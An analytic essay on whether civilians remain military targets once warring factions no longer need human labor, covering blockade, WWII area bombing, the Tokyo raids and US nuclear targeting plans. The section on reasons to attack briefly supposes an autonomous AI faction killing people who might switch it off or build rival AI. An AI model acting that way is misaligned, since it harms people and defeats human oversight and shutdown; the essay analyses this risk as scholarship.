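# Whether human populations remain military targets once warring factions no longer depend on human labor

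## What makes a population a military target

Since 1914, governments that attacked civilians have often justified it by pointing to the work civilians do, such as building weapons, growing food for soldiers, running trains and raising future conscripts. In the Second World War, air forces extended this reasoning to workers' homes and bombed whole districts of them. If machines take over production, command and fighting, this justification will no longer apply. People will not necessarily be safer, because governments have also had other reasons to attack populations, and the need for people's work was one of the better reasons to keep them alive.

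A *faction* is any side in a war, which may be a state, an armed group, an AI system that acts for itself, or people whom AI systems serve. *Labor dependence* is how far a faction needs human work to produce, command and fight. In 2026, every state and armed group still depends heavily on human labor, so the situation this report considers has not yet occurred.

### Labor cuts both ways

When a town's machinists make artillery shells for one side in a war, the other side has a reason to kill them or drive them out. If that side captures the town, it has a reason to feed and guard them instead, because they can now make shells for it. Both reasons depend on the machinists' work being useful, so both disappear if robots replace them.

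The reason to attack the machinists depends on how much the defender needs them, while the reason to spare them depends on how much the attacker could use them later. Because one faction may automate long before the other, there are four possible situations: both, neither, or only one of the two has automated.

| | The attacker could use the people's work | The attacker has no use for it |
|---|---|---|
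| **The defender needs the people's work** | Labor gives a reason to attack and a reason to spare | Labor gives a reason to attack only |
| **The defender does not need it** | Labor gives a reason to spare only | Labor gives neither reason |

The case at issue is the bottom right corner, where neither faction needs human work. The top right corner looks worst for workers because an automated attacker faces an enemy that still depends on them, so it gains something by killing them and loses nothing. A war could well start in that position before both sides were fully automated.

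How much an attacker cares about each loss also depends on whether it expects to rule the town. A faction that can only strike with missiles, and never hopes to hold the town, cares about stopping residents from making shells. Automating that work removes a reason to target them. A faction that plans to occupy the town also cares about the work residents could do for it later, so automation removes a reason to spare them.

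Writers on the subject tend to stress either the hopeful or the grim side of declining dependence on human labor. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, a study of how remotely operated weapons change the politics of war, argues that if human soldiers hardly count any more, a victor has less need to depopulate a beaten country to keep it weak, though he is far from hopeful overall. Drago and Laine take a grimmer view in their 2025 essay *The Intelligence Curse*, arguing that powerful actors who draw their revenue from AI will get no return on schooling, wages or unemployment support, and so will stop paying for them. They are writing about how the powerful treat their own people, but a conqueror has even fewer ties to the people it conquers. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) presents a formal model in which low labor productivity is one of the conditions that make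 mass killing more likely.

A faction that no longer needs a population's labor loses one reason to keep people alive, but this does not give it a reason to kill them. It might ignore them or let them go hungry, which could be terrible but would not make them a military target. Attacks use up munitions and time and may provoke retaliation, so a faction needs a reason to make them. Whether populations remain targets therefore depends mostly on reasons for attacking them that never involved their labor.

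### Four ways a faction can depend on people

A faction can need people for production, soldiering, command, and revenue or consent. Production includes the arms industry and the factories, farms and power stations that support an army. Soldiering means fighting and guarding. Command includes the officers who give orders and the officials who carry them out. Revenue or consent is a looser category that includes paying taxes, obeying without constant force, voting, and giving a government its claim to rule.

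*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could gradually lose influence as AI replaces them, describes all four kinds of need. Its main claim about states is that they serve their citizens largely because they depend on them. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. The closest existing parallel in the paper is the rentier state, which lives on income from a source such as oil and can be less responsive to its citizens because it taxes them less.

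In the war considered here, production, soldiering and command no longer need people, though a government may still depend on them for revenue or consent. It probably depends on them less for revenue once production is automated because, as *Gradual Disempowerment* points out, a state whose AI systems do most of the work will collect most of its taxes from what those systems earn. It could need their consent for longer. A government with a fully automated army might still hold elections and leave office if it lost them, and human shareholders might still own the robots, but neither is guaranteed. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots become legal persons and then the main producers and consumers, until humans are a minority of the electorate with little power even as a bloc.

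Partial automation is a misleading guide to full automation because it can increase the danger to the people who are still needed. When Gartzke wrote, armies had only partly succeeded in using machines in battle because combat still required human judgement. He argues that the few soldiers who remain among the machines are especially attractive targets. The same should be true behind the lines. Suppose a plant that once employed 5,000 people now runs with 40 technicians whom nobody can replace. An enemy that wants to stop the plant no longer has a reason to target the other 4,960, but has a stronger reason to target the technicians. Likewise, a faction that automates its infantry but keeps human generals makes those generals more valuable targets. The danger to workers therefore need not fall steadily as automation advances, and for some it rises until machines can replace them too.

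### The factory and the town

Suppose a factory staffed entirely by robots stands beside a town. An attacker bombs the factory to stop it making drones, knowing that some bombs will miss, and thirty people in the nearest streets die. Those deaths are *incidental harm* because the attacker foresaw them but did not need them. The raid would have worked just as well if the town had been empty.

The next week, the attacker bombs the town's apartment blocks so that the government will give in to spare its people, and thirty more die. This is *targeting*, which means attacking people because harming or removing them serves the attacker's aim. Bombing an empty town would not have put the same pressure on the government.

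The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* compares a tactical bomber and a terror bomber whose raids cause the same number of deaths with the same certainty. The doctrine holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. Even when the deaths are a side effect, as in the tactical bomber's raid, they must be in proportion to the good the raid does, and on plausible versions of the doctrine the attacker must also look for less harmful ways of achieving that good.

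The distinction also helps predict what attackers will do, because automation affects the two kinds of harm differently. Replacing factory workers with machines removes one reason to target them but does not protect people who live near the factory. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), an analysis of strategic competition over AI, describes attacks on the data centers that train and run military AI systems as plausible. A strike on such a center's power supply might also cut power to a hospital on the same grid, endangering patients even though they have no part in the war.

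In an ordinary factory, it is harder to distinguish intended harm from side effects. Bombs that fall during a shift destroy the lathes and kill the people who know how to run them. The attacker gains from both, so it is unclear whether the workers were also a target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a general form of this difficulty as the problem of closeness, in which some harms are so closely tied to the means an agent chooses that calling them side effects sounds like an excuse. The robot factory is a clearer case because it has no workers to target, and an attacker who goes on to bomb the apartment blocks must have some purpose other than halting production.

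### Reasons to attack

Gartzke divides the uses of violence into conquest, which takes something, and coercion, which gets someone else to hand it over or change course. In his example, a mugger who demands money is using coercion, even if he hurts the victim, because the victim still decides whether to comply. If the mugger knocks the victim out and goes through his pockets, he is using conquest. People who have never worked for the enemy can still be in the way of a conquest or be used to coerce the enemy.

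The possible reasons for attacking a population are these:

- To cut production. Dead, injured or homeless workers make fewer weapons. This reason goes when production no longer needs them, and the attacker turns to the machines.
- To cut recruitment. An attacker may kill or expel people who could serve as soldiers, including children who could serve in fifteen years. This reason goes when soldiering no longer needs people.
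- To coerce. The attacker hurts people until their government prefers conceding to watching more of it. The victims can be pensioners or infants. What the attacker does need is a decision-maker on the other side who minds their deaths.
- To clear land. An attacker that wants the ground can evict or murder whoever lives on it. The inhabitants' work used to be one argument for letting them stay.
- To erase claims or votes. Some groups hold a *head-count claim*, an entitlement to votes, income or territory that grows with the number of living members. Killing members shrinks the claim. If most people come to live on payments that they receive simply for being alive, such claims could become the largest thing they own.
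- To kill principals. A *principal* is a person or body whose instructions or interests an AI system serves. An attacker that cannot beat the system might try to kill the people it works for, in the hope that it will stop or change sides. Whether it would do so depends on how its makers designed it.
- To remove obstacles or possible makers of rival AI. People can sabotage power lines or try to switch a system off, and *Gradual Disempowerment* warns of states that come to see human beings as "potential threats or inconveniences to be managed". People who have built one AI system may also be able to build another, which a ruling AI system might regard as a danger in itself.

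Of the reasons to attack a population, only cutting production and cutting recruitment depend directly on the enemy's need for human labor. Coercion depends on it indirectly. A government that needs its people has a selfish motive to protect them, so a threat against them matters even to a ruler who feels nothing for them. Without that need, the threat works only on a ruler who cares about them or must answer to someone who does.

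A faction might target a population for fear that its people could build a rival AI. Like the old argument about workers, this reasoning concerns what people are able to make, but it applies even if nobody employs them. A retired engineer could be a target, and so could a student who has not yet learned how to build one.

### Reasons to spare

Automation completely removes one reason to spare people, which is that their labor can be captured. Allies, law, reputation and the resources an attack would take are still reasons to spare them, though some of these become weaker.

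A faction may gain more from winning over people on the enemy's side than from killing them. They can pass on information, desert, or turn against their rulers, and outside powers may support a faction that treats them well. In *Violence and Restraint in Civil War*, Stanton argues that restraint can make strategic sense when a faction needs the support of constituencies at home or abroad. Full automation weakens part of this reason for restraint, because a friendly population has less to offer when the enemy's army has no soldiers who might desert and its factories have no workers who might strike.

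The law of war's central rule for protecting civilians is that combatants must "not make civilians the object of attack" (quoted in Wood, 2026, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*). A separate definition covers the military objectives, such as arms factories, that an attacker may strike. The rule protects civilians whether or not they are useful. But its force depends on factions accepting it or fearing the consequences of breaking it, and an AI system acting for itself is not a party to any treaty.

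Reputation can restrain a faction even without courts, because a faction known for massacring people who surrender gives its next opponent a reason to fight on. Gartzke lists social standing, law and coalition-building among the things that might still keep a faction from going to war even if it would lose nothing material by fighting. It seems fair to extend the point to killing civilians.

The likelihood of an attack on a population also depends on the risk to the attacker. Gartzke observes that harming others has usually meant exposing oneself to harm, and that remotely operated weapons have begun to change this. Automating its own forces therefore makes killing less risky for an attacker, whether or not the victims' jobs have been automated. It may also remove a restraint, since human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd.

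## Workers as targets, 1914 to 1945

In the First World War, armies used up shells faster than anyone had planned for, and governments moved millions of people, many of them women, into factories to make more. A machinist in Essen or Coventry became almost as important to the front as a gunner. Enemy armies could rarely reach these workers, but navies could cut off their food.

British naval officers had been planning a blockade since 1905, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Blockade of Germany*. During the war, Britain and Germany tried to starve each other, Britain with surface ships and Germany with submarines. A food blockade reaches everyone, so it attacks both labor and morale. A hungry machinist works more slowly and is more likely to strike. Harrison and Voth's *War of attrition* (2025) recounts that malnutrition and a wave of strikes preceded revolution in Germany in 1918, and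 that many Germans blamed the blockade. They probably blamed it too much, since Broadberry and Vonyó's *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1* attributes at most about a quarter of the fall in German food consumption to it. Most of the fall came from a collapse in Germany's own food production, because the country had mobilized too heavily for war.

### Labor, morale or machines

Between the wars, airmen worked out how to attack the home front directly. The Italian general Giulio Douhet argued in *The Command of the Air* (1921) that bombers should attack cities with explosives, fire and poison gas until the inhabitants made their government give up. His target was morale, so his plan did not distinguish munitions workers from schoolteachers.

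Hugh Trenchard, who led Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) through the 1920s, also put fear above physical damage, but as a way to disrupt work. In a 1928 memorandum to the other service chiefs, he defended raids that frightened munitions workers away from their factories and dockers away from arms shipments. He rejected bombing a city merely to terrorize its people, though people under attack would have had trouble telling the two kinds of raid apart.

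Instructors at the US Army's Air Corps Tactical School wanted bombers to target machinery. Their "industrial web" theory of the 1930s held that modern industries depend on each other so closely that destroying a few well-chosen plants could stop a whole economy. They hoped this would also break the enemy's will. Harrison and Voth describe the wartime version, which drew on the economist Wassily Leontief's work on how industries supply one another. American planners looked for goods that many war industries needed, such as ball bearings and synthetic oil, and expected shortages to spread from there.

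The RAF also tried to hit factories and oil plants, but it lost too many aircraft by day and its crews could not find the targets at night. In August 1941, the civil servant David Bensusan-Butt compared 633 target photographs with the crews' claims and concluded that fewer than a third of sorties had come within five miles of the target. On 14 February 1942, the Air Ministry ordered RAF Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. The reasoning was that if crews could find nothing smaller than a town, they could best cut production by wrecking the districts where workers lived.

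### Lord Cherwell's arithmetic

Six weeks later, on 30 March, Lord Cherwell sent Churchill a minute that became known as the dehousing paper. Cherwell, born Frederick Lindemann, was a physicist and the government's chief scientific adviser. City bombing was already policy by then, but others in the government wanted to give its resources to the army and navy, and Cherwell was making the case for keeping it. His calculation ran as follows:

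1. German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other towns had shown that one ton of bombs on a built-up area demolished 20 to 40 dwellings and made 100 to 200 people homeless.
2. Each new bomber would fly about 14 missions in its lifetime with about 3 tons of bombs, or roughly 40 tons in all. Dropped on built-up areas, those 40 tons would make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless.
3. Britain expected to build about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half of their total load fell on built-up areas, that would be 200,000 tons, enough to make 20 to 40 million people homeless. (Cherwell left this multiplication to the reader.)
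4. Some 22 million Germans, about a third of the population, lived in the 58 towns with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The great majority of them would therefore lose their homes.

Cherwell's argument that destroying homes would lead to victory relied on a claim about psychology. He wrote that people seemed to mind losing their home more than losing friends or even relatives. Because Hull had shown signs of strain after losing a tenth of its houses, he reasoned that ten times as much harm to each large German town would break the people's spirit. J. D. Bernal and Solly Zuckerman, the scientists who had studied Hull and Birmingham, published their findings nine days after the minute. They found anxiety, but no mass antisocial behavior and no measurable effect on the health of either town.

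Cherwell also assumed that the last ton of bombs would do as much as the first, although a bomb that falls on an already ruined street makes nobody homeless. He gave no estimate of lost working hours or weapons production, and he mentioned damage to factories only as a bonus he had not counted.

Cherwell's critics disputed his figures. Henry Tizard, another senior scientific adviser, expected 7,000 bombers instead of 10,000, and thought that no more than a quarter of the bombs would land on target. With those figures, Cherwell's method gives 70,000 tons of bombs on target and 7 to 14 million people homeless. In a minute to Lord Cherwell on 20 April 1942, Tizard added that the policy could not be decisive before mid-1943. In a letter to Sir Archibald Sinclair, the air minister, the same day, he did not reject the policy but said it could succeed only on a much larger scale. Patrick Blackett,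 a physicist who directed operational research for the navy, judged that Cherwell had overestimated the results by 600 percent. Cherwell replied to Tizard on 22 April that even Tizard's low figures would mean catastrophe for Germany.

The critics turned out to be closer. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), a large official inquiry, counted 7.5 million Germans made homeless over the whole war. In that time the Allies dropped 1.36 million tons of bombs inside Germany, nearly seven times Cherwell's 200,000. The comparison is rough because many of those bombs were aimed at railways and oil plants.

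### The workshops of Tokyo

American bombers began their main campaign against Japan in November 1944 by attacking aircraft plants from about 30,000 feet, and fewer than 10 percent of their bombs hit the target areas. On 9 March 1945 they switched to night raids with incendiaries from about 7,000 feet. The first raid burned fifteen square miles of Tokyo and, by the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's estimate, killed or injured about 185,000 people. Over the whole campaign, they dropped 104,000 tons of bombs on 66 urban areas and about 14,000 tons on aircraft factories.

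American commanders defended the fires as attacks on production. They argued that Japan had spread its war production among homes and small workshops, so no clear line separated factories from neighborhoods. Curtis LeMay, the general who ordered the raids, later wrote of drill presses standing in the ruins of burned houses.

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found this claim partly true. By 1944, Japan had almost eliminated home industry from its war economy, but it still relied on plants with fewer than 250 workers for parts. Such plants made about half of Tokyo's industrial output. The fires damaged them badly, and the loss of small suppliers later held back radar and radio production. The argument therefore holds up fairly well for small plants but poorly for homes. Because it is about where the machines were, it doesn't depend on anyone's labor.

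### Working hours, output and morale

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that Japan's labor force had not shrunk much and that an overall lack of labor was not what held production down. The share of working hours lost to all causes did rise, from 20 percent in 1944 to over 40 percent in July 1945, as it would if bombing workers' districts had cut production through labor. But those causes included hunger, sickness, air-raid alerts and "enforced idleness", which meant that people had nothing to do because the refineries were out of oil and the steel mills lacked ore and coke.

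Bombing did reduce the output of Japanese factories. In a sample of plants in 39 cities, bomb-damaged plants were producing 27 percent of their 1944 peak by July 1945, while undamaged plants were producing 54 percent. The undamaged plants had lost output largely because the Allies had cut off imports. The Survey estimated that even without any bombing of cities or industry, the loss of imports would have pushed war production 40 to 50 percent below its peak.

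Harrison and Voth compare American and British estimates of how much bombing reduced German production. Using a sample of ten cities, the Americans estimated that area raids reduced Germany's total production, including civilian goods, by 2.5 percent in 1942, 9 percent in 1943 and 17 percent in 1944. The British Bombing Survey Unit compared 21 heavily bombed towns with 14 that had largely escaped. Output rose in both groups between April 1943 and June 1944, but the bombed towns fell 13.7 percent short of the others. For war production alone, the shortfall was only about 6 percent, and it shrank over time because German officials learned to shift the losses to civilian industry.

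Germany could do this because it had labor to spare. Many factories ran a single shift, and relatively few German women had joined the industrial workforce. By 1944, one in five civilian workers in industry, transport and agriculture was a foreigner, and many of these foreigners were forced to work. An attacker trying to stop German production by removing workers first had to use up this spare labor. Factories also tended to be on the edges of cities, away from the worst of the bombing.

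The numbers may understate the effects of the city raids. As Harrison and Voth point out, comparing bombed towns with unbombed ones misses any harm that spread from one to the other. They also note that German war production first fell short of its potential in the spring of 1943, when the RAF was attacking the industrial towns of the Ruhr. Some of that loss came through labor. German steelmakers had to record why they lost production, and for 1943 they attributed more of the loss to air-raid alerts than to damage from the raids.

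Bombing lowered German civilians' morale a great deal but their productivity only somewhat. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947) drew on interviews with 3,711 German civilians in 34 towns in the summer of 1945. Morale was clearly lower in lightly bombed towns than in unbombed ones, but it was no worse in the most heavily bombed towns than in similar towns that had suffered much less. This counts against Cherwell's belief that ten times the damage would bring ten times the harm. Bombing left people apathetic and ready for the war to end, but they mostly kept going to work, partly out of habit and partly because they feared the police.

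More recent work gives morale a little more weight. Harrison and Voth report a study by Adena and colleagues of 911 German cities. Among cities that were bombed at some point, the chance of a resistance group starting up was 7.6 percent in a month without bombing and 17.6 percent in a month with it. Bombing pushed some Germans to act against the regime, but never enough to threaten it.

In Japan, the share of people who believed the country could not win rose from 10 percent in December 1944 to 68 percent just before the surrender, and more than half of them gave air attack as the main reason. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that the leaders' inability to protect the population was one of the important reasons they surrendered. It also thought that most Japanese would probably have gone on passively facing death if the emperor had ordered it. Statistical studies beginning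 in the 1990s address whether bombing civilians generally makes governments concede.

### Oil and railways

The attacks on oil had a larger and faster effect. Germany's synthetic oil plants were producing 316,000 tons a month when the main raids on them began in May 1944, and only 17,000 by September. In early 1945 the German army massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula to stop the Soviet advance, but the tanks had no gasoline, so Soviet forces overran them.

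The United States Strategic Bombing Survey called the attack on transport the decisive blow to the German economy. German railways loaded about 900,000 freight cars in one week of August 1944 and 214,000 in one week of March 1945. Most German industry ran on coal, which the railways could no longer deliver. The British Bombing Survey Unit examined 31 railway districts and found that the 23 attacked by Allied aircraft accounted for the entire decline in shipments. War production fell a month or two after rail shipments did.

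Comparing the oil and rail campaigns with city bombing is not quite fair, because those campaigns came when the Allies had far more bombers and had largely beaten the German air force. City raids also grew heavier in the same months, and the American survey could not separate their effects from those of Germany's other problems. But the Ruhr offers a clue. Steel production there fell by 80 percent in the second half of 1944 under attacks on both cities and transport, mainly because of broken power, gas and water lines and blocked transport. There is little sign that a shortage of steelworkers was the problem.

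Attacks on machines did not always work either. American bombers hit the ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt, which made about half of Germany's supply, and cut production there to 35 percent of its earlier level. The raids had no measurable effect on essential war production. Germany had stocks and could redesign equipment to use other bearings, and machine tools survived much better than the buildings around them. Attacks on oil and transport were more effective because so much else depended on them and there was no good substitute.

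### Was labor the real motive?

In his minute, at least, Cherwell's aim was to damage German morale. He counted residents, including children and pensioners, and chose towns by population because large towns were easy to find. If he had mainly wanted to deprive German factories of workers, he would have estimated how many working hours the factories would lose.

The British campaign as a whole is harder to judge. The February 1942 order singled out industrial workers, and the RAF put great effort into bombing the Ruhr, where much of Germany's heavy industry was. Officers could honestly believe that workers who lost their homes would miss shifts, and they had poor information about how quickly German output recovered. But Harrison and Voth describe Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, and Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, as stressing the psychological effect of bombing on whole communities.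 The RAF probably bombed cities because cities were what it could hit, expected most of the effect to come from damaged morale, and used the workers' role in production to give the policy a military purpose, much as Trenchard had in 1928. If so, automation would remove that justification, but much of the motive for bombing cities would remain.

### The same attacks on factories without workers

If German and Japanese factories had run without any workers, attacks on oil, railways and canals would have served the same purpose, because machines need fuel and materials. Power stations would have been even better targets than they were. The Allies never made German electricity a priority because they wrongly believed the grid could reroute power around its losses. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey calculated afterwards that destroying 45 large plants would have removed almost 40 percent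 of generating capacity.

A factory that ran without operators might still have needed people to repair it, and those repair crews would have remained worth attacking. After the first raid on Leuna, the largest synthetic oil plant, several thousand men had it partly running again in about ten days. Germany used as many as 350,000 men to repair and disperse its oil industry.

If Tokyo's workshops had been automated, the fire raids would have served to cut production only where those workshops still stood among houses. Small plants presumably clustered there in part because their workers lived nearby, and an owner with no workers could have moved elsewhere. If the workshops had stayed, fires could still have destroyed them, and the deaths of the neighbors would have been incidental harm.

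If industry had not needed workers, starving them, burning their homes and keeping them awake at night would not have reduced output. Cherwell's plan would have needed little change as an attack on morale, because it never depended on the victims' jobs. But low morale would have had fewer ways to hurt the war effort. Unhappy Germans could strike in 1918, but people whose work nobody needed could have put pressure on the government only in other ways, such as protest or revolt. The Nazi police suppressed that kind of pressure even while the regime still needed its workers.

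City raids also tied up German forces in defense, as even Tizard accepted. Harrison and Voth note that from 1942 Germany kept more fighters in the west and over its own territory than on the eastern front. If factories ran without workers, an attacker could still draw off interceptors and guns by raiding cities, but only if the defending government wanted to protect them. A government that did not care about the residents could move the guns to its power stations.

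## Industry, people and leaders in nuclear war plans since 1945

The atomic bomb let a single aircraft do the damage that had taken hundreds over Tokyo, and American planners at first meant to use it similarly. They had few bombs and poor maps of Soviet industry, so they aimed at cities. Their plan at the end of 1948 was to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. In 1949, a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon judged that this would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself bring surrender.

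Strategists later distinguished *counterforce* strikes, which aim at the enemy's weapons and armed forces, from *countervalue* strikes, which aim at what the enemy values, such as cities, industry and people. Countervalue targets include both a steelworks and its workers' families, although an attacker could want to destroy one without the other. Since 1945, American officials have given several reasons for hitting cities, and some depend much more than others on the enemy's need for human labor.

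### A target category called "population"

By the mid-1950s, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bomber force, feared a sudden Soviet air attack and had made Soviet air bases its first priority and cities its second. In June 1956, SAC planners completed a study of the weapons they would need by 1959. The National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that gets secret records declassified, published it in 2015. The planners listed more than 1,100 airfields and, for a later phase they called "systematic destruction", more than 1,200 cities from East Germany to China. Moscow alone had 179 aiming points. The targets there included power grids, rail yards, machine-tool factories and a plant that made penicillin.

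Most of this followed the old aim of stopping production. But the planners also gave the cities on their detailed lists a separate target category, number 275, called "population", without explaining why. The National Security Archive thinks the category was probably a legacy of earlier ideas about morale, and cites a 1940 lecture in which Major Muir Fairchild of the Air Corps Tactical School argued that frightened civilians would force their government to give in. If so, the victims' jobs were irrelevant. The category also conflicted with the standards of the air force's leaders, who accepted mass civilian deaths from attacks on military targets but ruled out attacking civilians intentionally. The study was a request for weapons, not a final war plan, so it does not prove that crews would have been ordered to bomb people as such.

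### One list for everything

The Air Force, Navy and Army had separate nuclear war plans with overlapping targets until 1960, when the Pentagon combined them in the Single Integrated Operational Plan. The first version, SIOP-62, was for fiscal year 1962. A staff study had compared a purely military target list, a purely urban and industrial one, and an "optimum mix" of both. The study favored the mix, which President Eisenhower approved in February 1960.

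*The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1961) is the text of a briefing for President Kennedy. It explains how planners cut a list of more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 installations. They found that 1,060 aiming points would cover all of them, because one weapon could destroy several neighboring installations. An average aiming point covered three or four installations and whatever homes lay between them. With 14 hours to prepare, American forces could launch 3,267 weapons.

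The briefers said that Kennedy could order his forces not to attack cities directly, but that carrying out only part of the plan would involve "grave risks". They had designed it to work as a whole, with later bombers relying on the damage earlier ones had done.

*U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), from the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, gives the Joint Chiefs' June 1961 estimates. An attack by the full U.S. force would kill 108 million of 217 million Soviets, or 54 percent. (Those figures don't agree, since 54 percent would be about 117 million.) The smaller force on alert would kill about 80 million. In China, where fewer people lived in cities, the full force would kill 104 million, or 16 percent.

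A month later, Kennedy heard another estimate, for an imagined war in 1963 that began with a Soviet surprise attack. It estimated that 67 million people in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China would be dead after a month, and that 48 to 71 million Americans would be killed outright (National Security Archive, 2014). The totals varied by tens of millions depending on who struck first and how many weapons survived to be launched.

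### Assured destruction

Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961, wanted alternatives to one enormous attack. By late 1962 the SIOP had five options, four of which left out urban-industrial targets. The National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* describes this as his search for a "no cities" strategy. But in 1963 he began to justify the size of the American arsenal by a different standard, *assured destruction*, which meant being able to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society even after a Soviet surprise attack.

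McNamara put numbers on this for President Johnson in the Defense Department's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces* of December 1964. He wrote that nobody could say precisely how much destruction was needed, but that killing a quarter of the Soviet population, or 55 million people, and destroying more than two-thirds of its industrial capacity would surely be enough. The thresholds changed over the decade:

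| Standard | People | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, SIOP guidance under review in June 1964 | None stated | 70 percent of factory floor space |
| Soviet Union, McNamara in December 1964 | 25 percent of the population | More than two-thirds of capacity |
| Soviet Union, later Pentagon standard | 20 to 25 percent of the population | 50 percent of capacity |
| China, SIOP guidance under review in June 1964 | None stated | 50 cities and 70 percent of factory floor space |
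| China, Joint Staff proposal of June 1964 | 30 percent of the urban population | 30 cities and 50 percent of factory floor space |

The lower figure for Soviet industry may partly reflect a change in how analysts measured damage. In the Defense Department's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), McNamara explained that his analysts had stopped giving extra weight to industries that supported war. Those industries were so concentrated that a few weapons could destroy a large share of them, so removing the extra weight lowered the calculated damage from the same attack.

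Two of McNamara's analysts, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, later said the thresholds were the secretary's judgment, which the president and Congress accepted. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on their account gives the underlying calculations. A hundred one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, 15 percent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. Two hundred would kill 21 percent of the population and destroy 72 percent of industry. The thresholds lay roughly where buying more weapons stopped being worthwhile, since the second hundred warheads added only 6 percentage points to the deaths and 13 to the industrial damage, and further warheads would add still less.

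The stated aim may not have determined the size of the force. According to a 1963 official comment published by the State Department, the Pentagon had justified its missiles by counterforce in 1961, by limiting damage to the United States in 1962 and by assured destruction in 1963. Over those years, the planned number of missiles went from 1,987 to 2,163 to 1,972.

Assured destruction was also a standard for buying weapons, but McNamara never turned it into a war plan. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China, Soviet Union* (2018) reports that the SIOP had no assured destruction option and remained mostly counterforce. In 1969, planners assigned only 11 percent of strategic forces to urban-industrial targets.

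### Counting workers instead of factories

In June 1964, the Joint Staff reviewed the SIOP guidance and raised the possibility of using "population loss as the primary yardstick", with only secondary attention to industrial damage. The National Security Archive reads this to mean that if enough urban workers, clerks and managers died, damage to their factories might matter less. This is the closest the declassified plans come to the wartime argument for bombing workers' districts. Historians don't know whether planners ever adopted the yardstick.

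China was a problem for any plan based on counting deaths. The Joint Staff calculated that killing 30 percent of all Chinese, or 212 million people, would take "an exorbitant weight of effort", because 84 percent of the population lived in the countryside. After the 30 largest cities, each further weapon would achieve much less. The staff lowered the requirement to 30 percent of city dwellers and half of factory floor space, and concluded that China would then "no longer be a viable nation", even though most of its farmers would still be alive. The staff therefore judged viability by urban industry and the people who ran it, and gave little weight to labor in general.

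### Preventing recovery

President Nixon was appalled by the scale of the SIOP and wanted smaller options. In January 1974 he signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), which called for limited strikes that might stop a nuclear war early. It also changed the purpose of the large strikes that would follow if the limited ones failed. The Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169, whose report prepared the way for the new policy, recommended hitting the political, economic and military targets "critical to the enemy's post-war power and recovery". The Defense Department's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Doctrine* describes the aim, if escalation got out of control, as maximizing American power relative to the enemy's after the war. Histories usually give the requirement as destroying 70 percent of the industry the Soviet Union would need to recover.

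In theory, preventing an enemy's recovery is a stronger reason to kill workers than stopping war production. A nuclear war might last days, too short a time for anything a machinist made during it to reach the front, but a machinist who survived could spend the next ten years rebuilding. American officials did not draw this conclusion, at least in public. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said in 1977 that the United States no longer targeted population as such and was targeting the Soviet capacity to recover.

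It was also difficult to know what would prevent recovery. No economy had ever been through such an attack, so planners had to guess which plants the survivors would need most. The Defense Department began a study of the question, *Analysis of Targets Pursuant to U.S. Nuclear Policy (NSDM 242)*, but the quality of any list of critical factories depended on how well planners could model a ruined economy.

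### What Soviet leaders valued

The historian Richard Pipes argued in 1977 that Americans were wrong to assume that Soviet leaders would see the loss of tens of millions of citizens as Americans would. The Soviet Union had lost at least 20 million people in the Second World War and emerged as a great power. Not all officials in the Carter administration agreed with Pipes about Soviet intentions, but many worried that the United States was threatening the wrong targets.

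They reasoned that deterrence has to work on the people who make the decision, and in Moscow that was a small group of party leaders. Those leaders had built deep shelters for themselves and spent heavily on their armed forces. They seemed to value their own survival, their control of the country and their military power at least as much as the lives of ordinary citizens. A threat to the leaders and their means of control would therefore work where a threat to citizens might fail.

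President Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59) on 25 July 1980. It gave priority to targeting Soviet nuclear and conventional forces, military command and communications, and industry that directly supported military operations. It also called for options to attack the system of political control and industry in general, and a president could withhold these attacks. In a speech on 20 August, Defense Secretary Harold Brown said that the United States had to threaten what Soviet leaders themselves valued.

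One objection to targeting leaders was that dead leaders cannot surrender. American officials had seen this problem earlier. By the late 1960s, the SIOP included a package of strikes on the high command in Moscow and Beijing. In 1968, State Department officials suggested sparing both capitals so that the United States could "have someone to talk to", according to the National Security Archive.

PD-59 also depended on a judgment about what Soviet leaders most feared losing. The twenty million Soviet deaths in the Second World War could have hardened them to loss or left them terrified of repeating it. Interviews with former Soviet officials give some support to the second possibility. The National Security Archive reports that political and military leaders feared an American first strike and that Alexei Kosygin, then a deputy premier, rejected striking first even to forestall an attack. But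 their fear of nuclear war doesn't show which losses they feared most, so it doesn't settle the argument for PD-59.

### Soviet, British and French aims

Much less is public about Soviet target lists. Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky's *Military Strategy*, a Soviet textbook first published in 1962, named the enemy's nuclear forces, armed forces, economy, and system of government and military control as the main targets. This list is close to the American optimum mix and does not include killing civilians as a separate aim.

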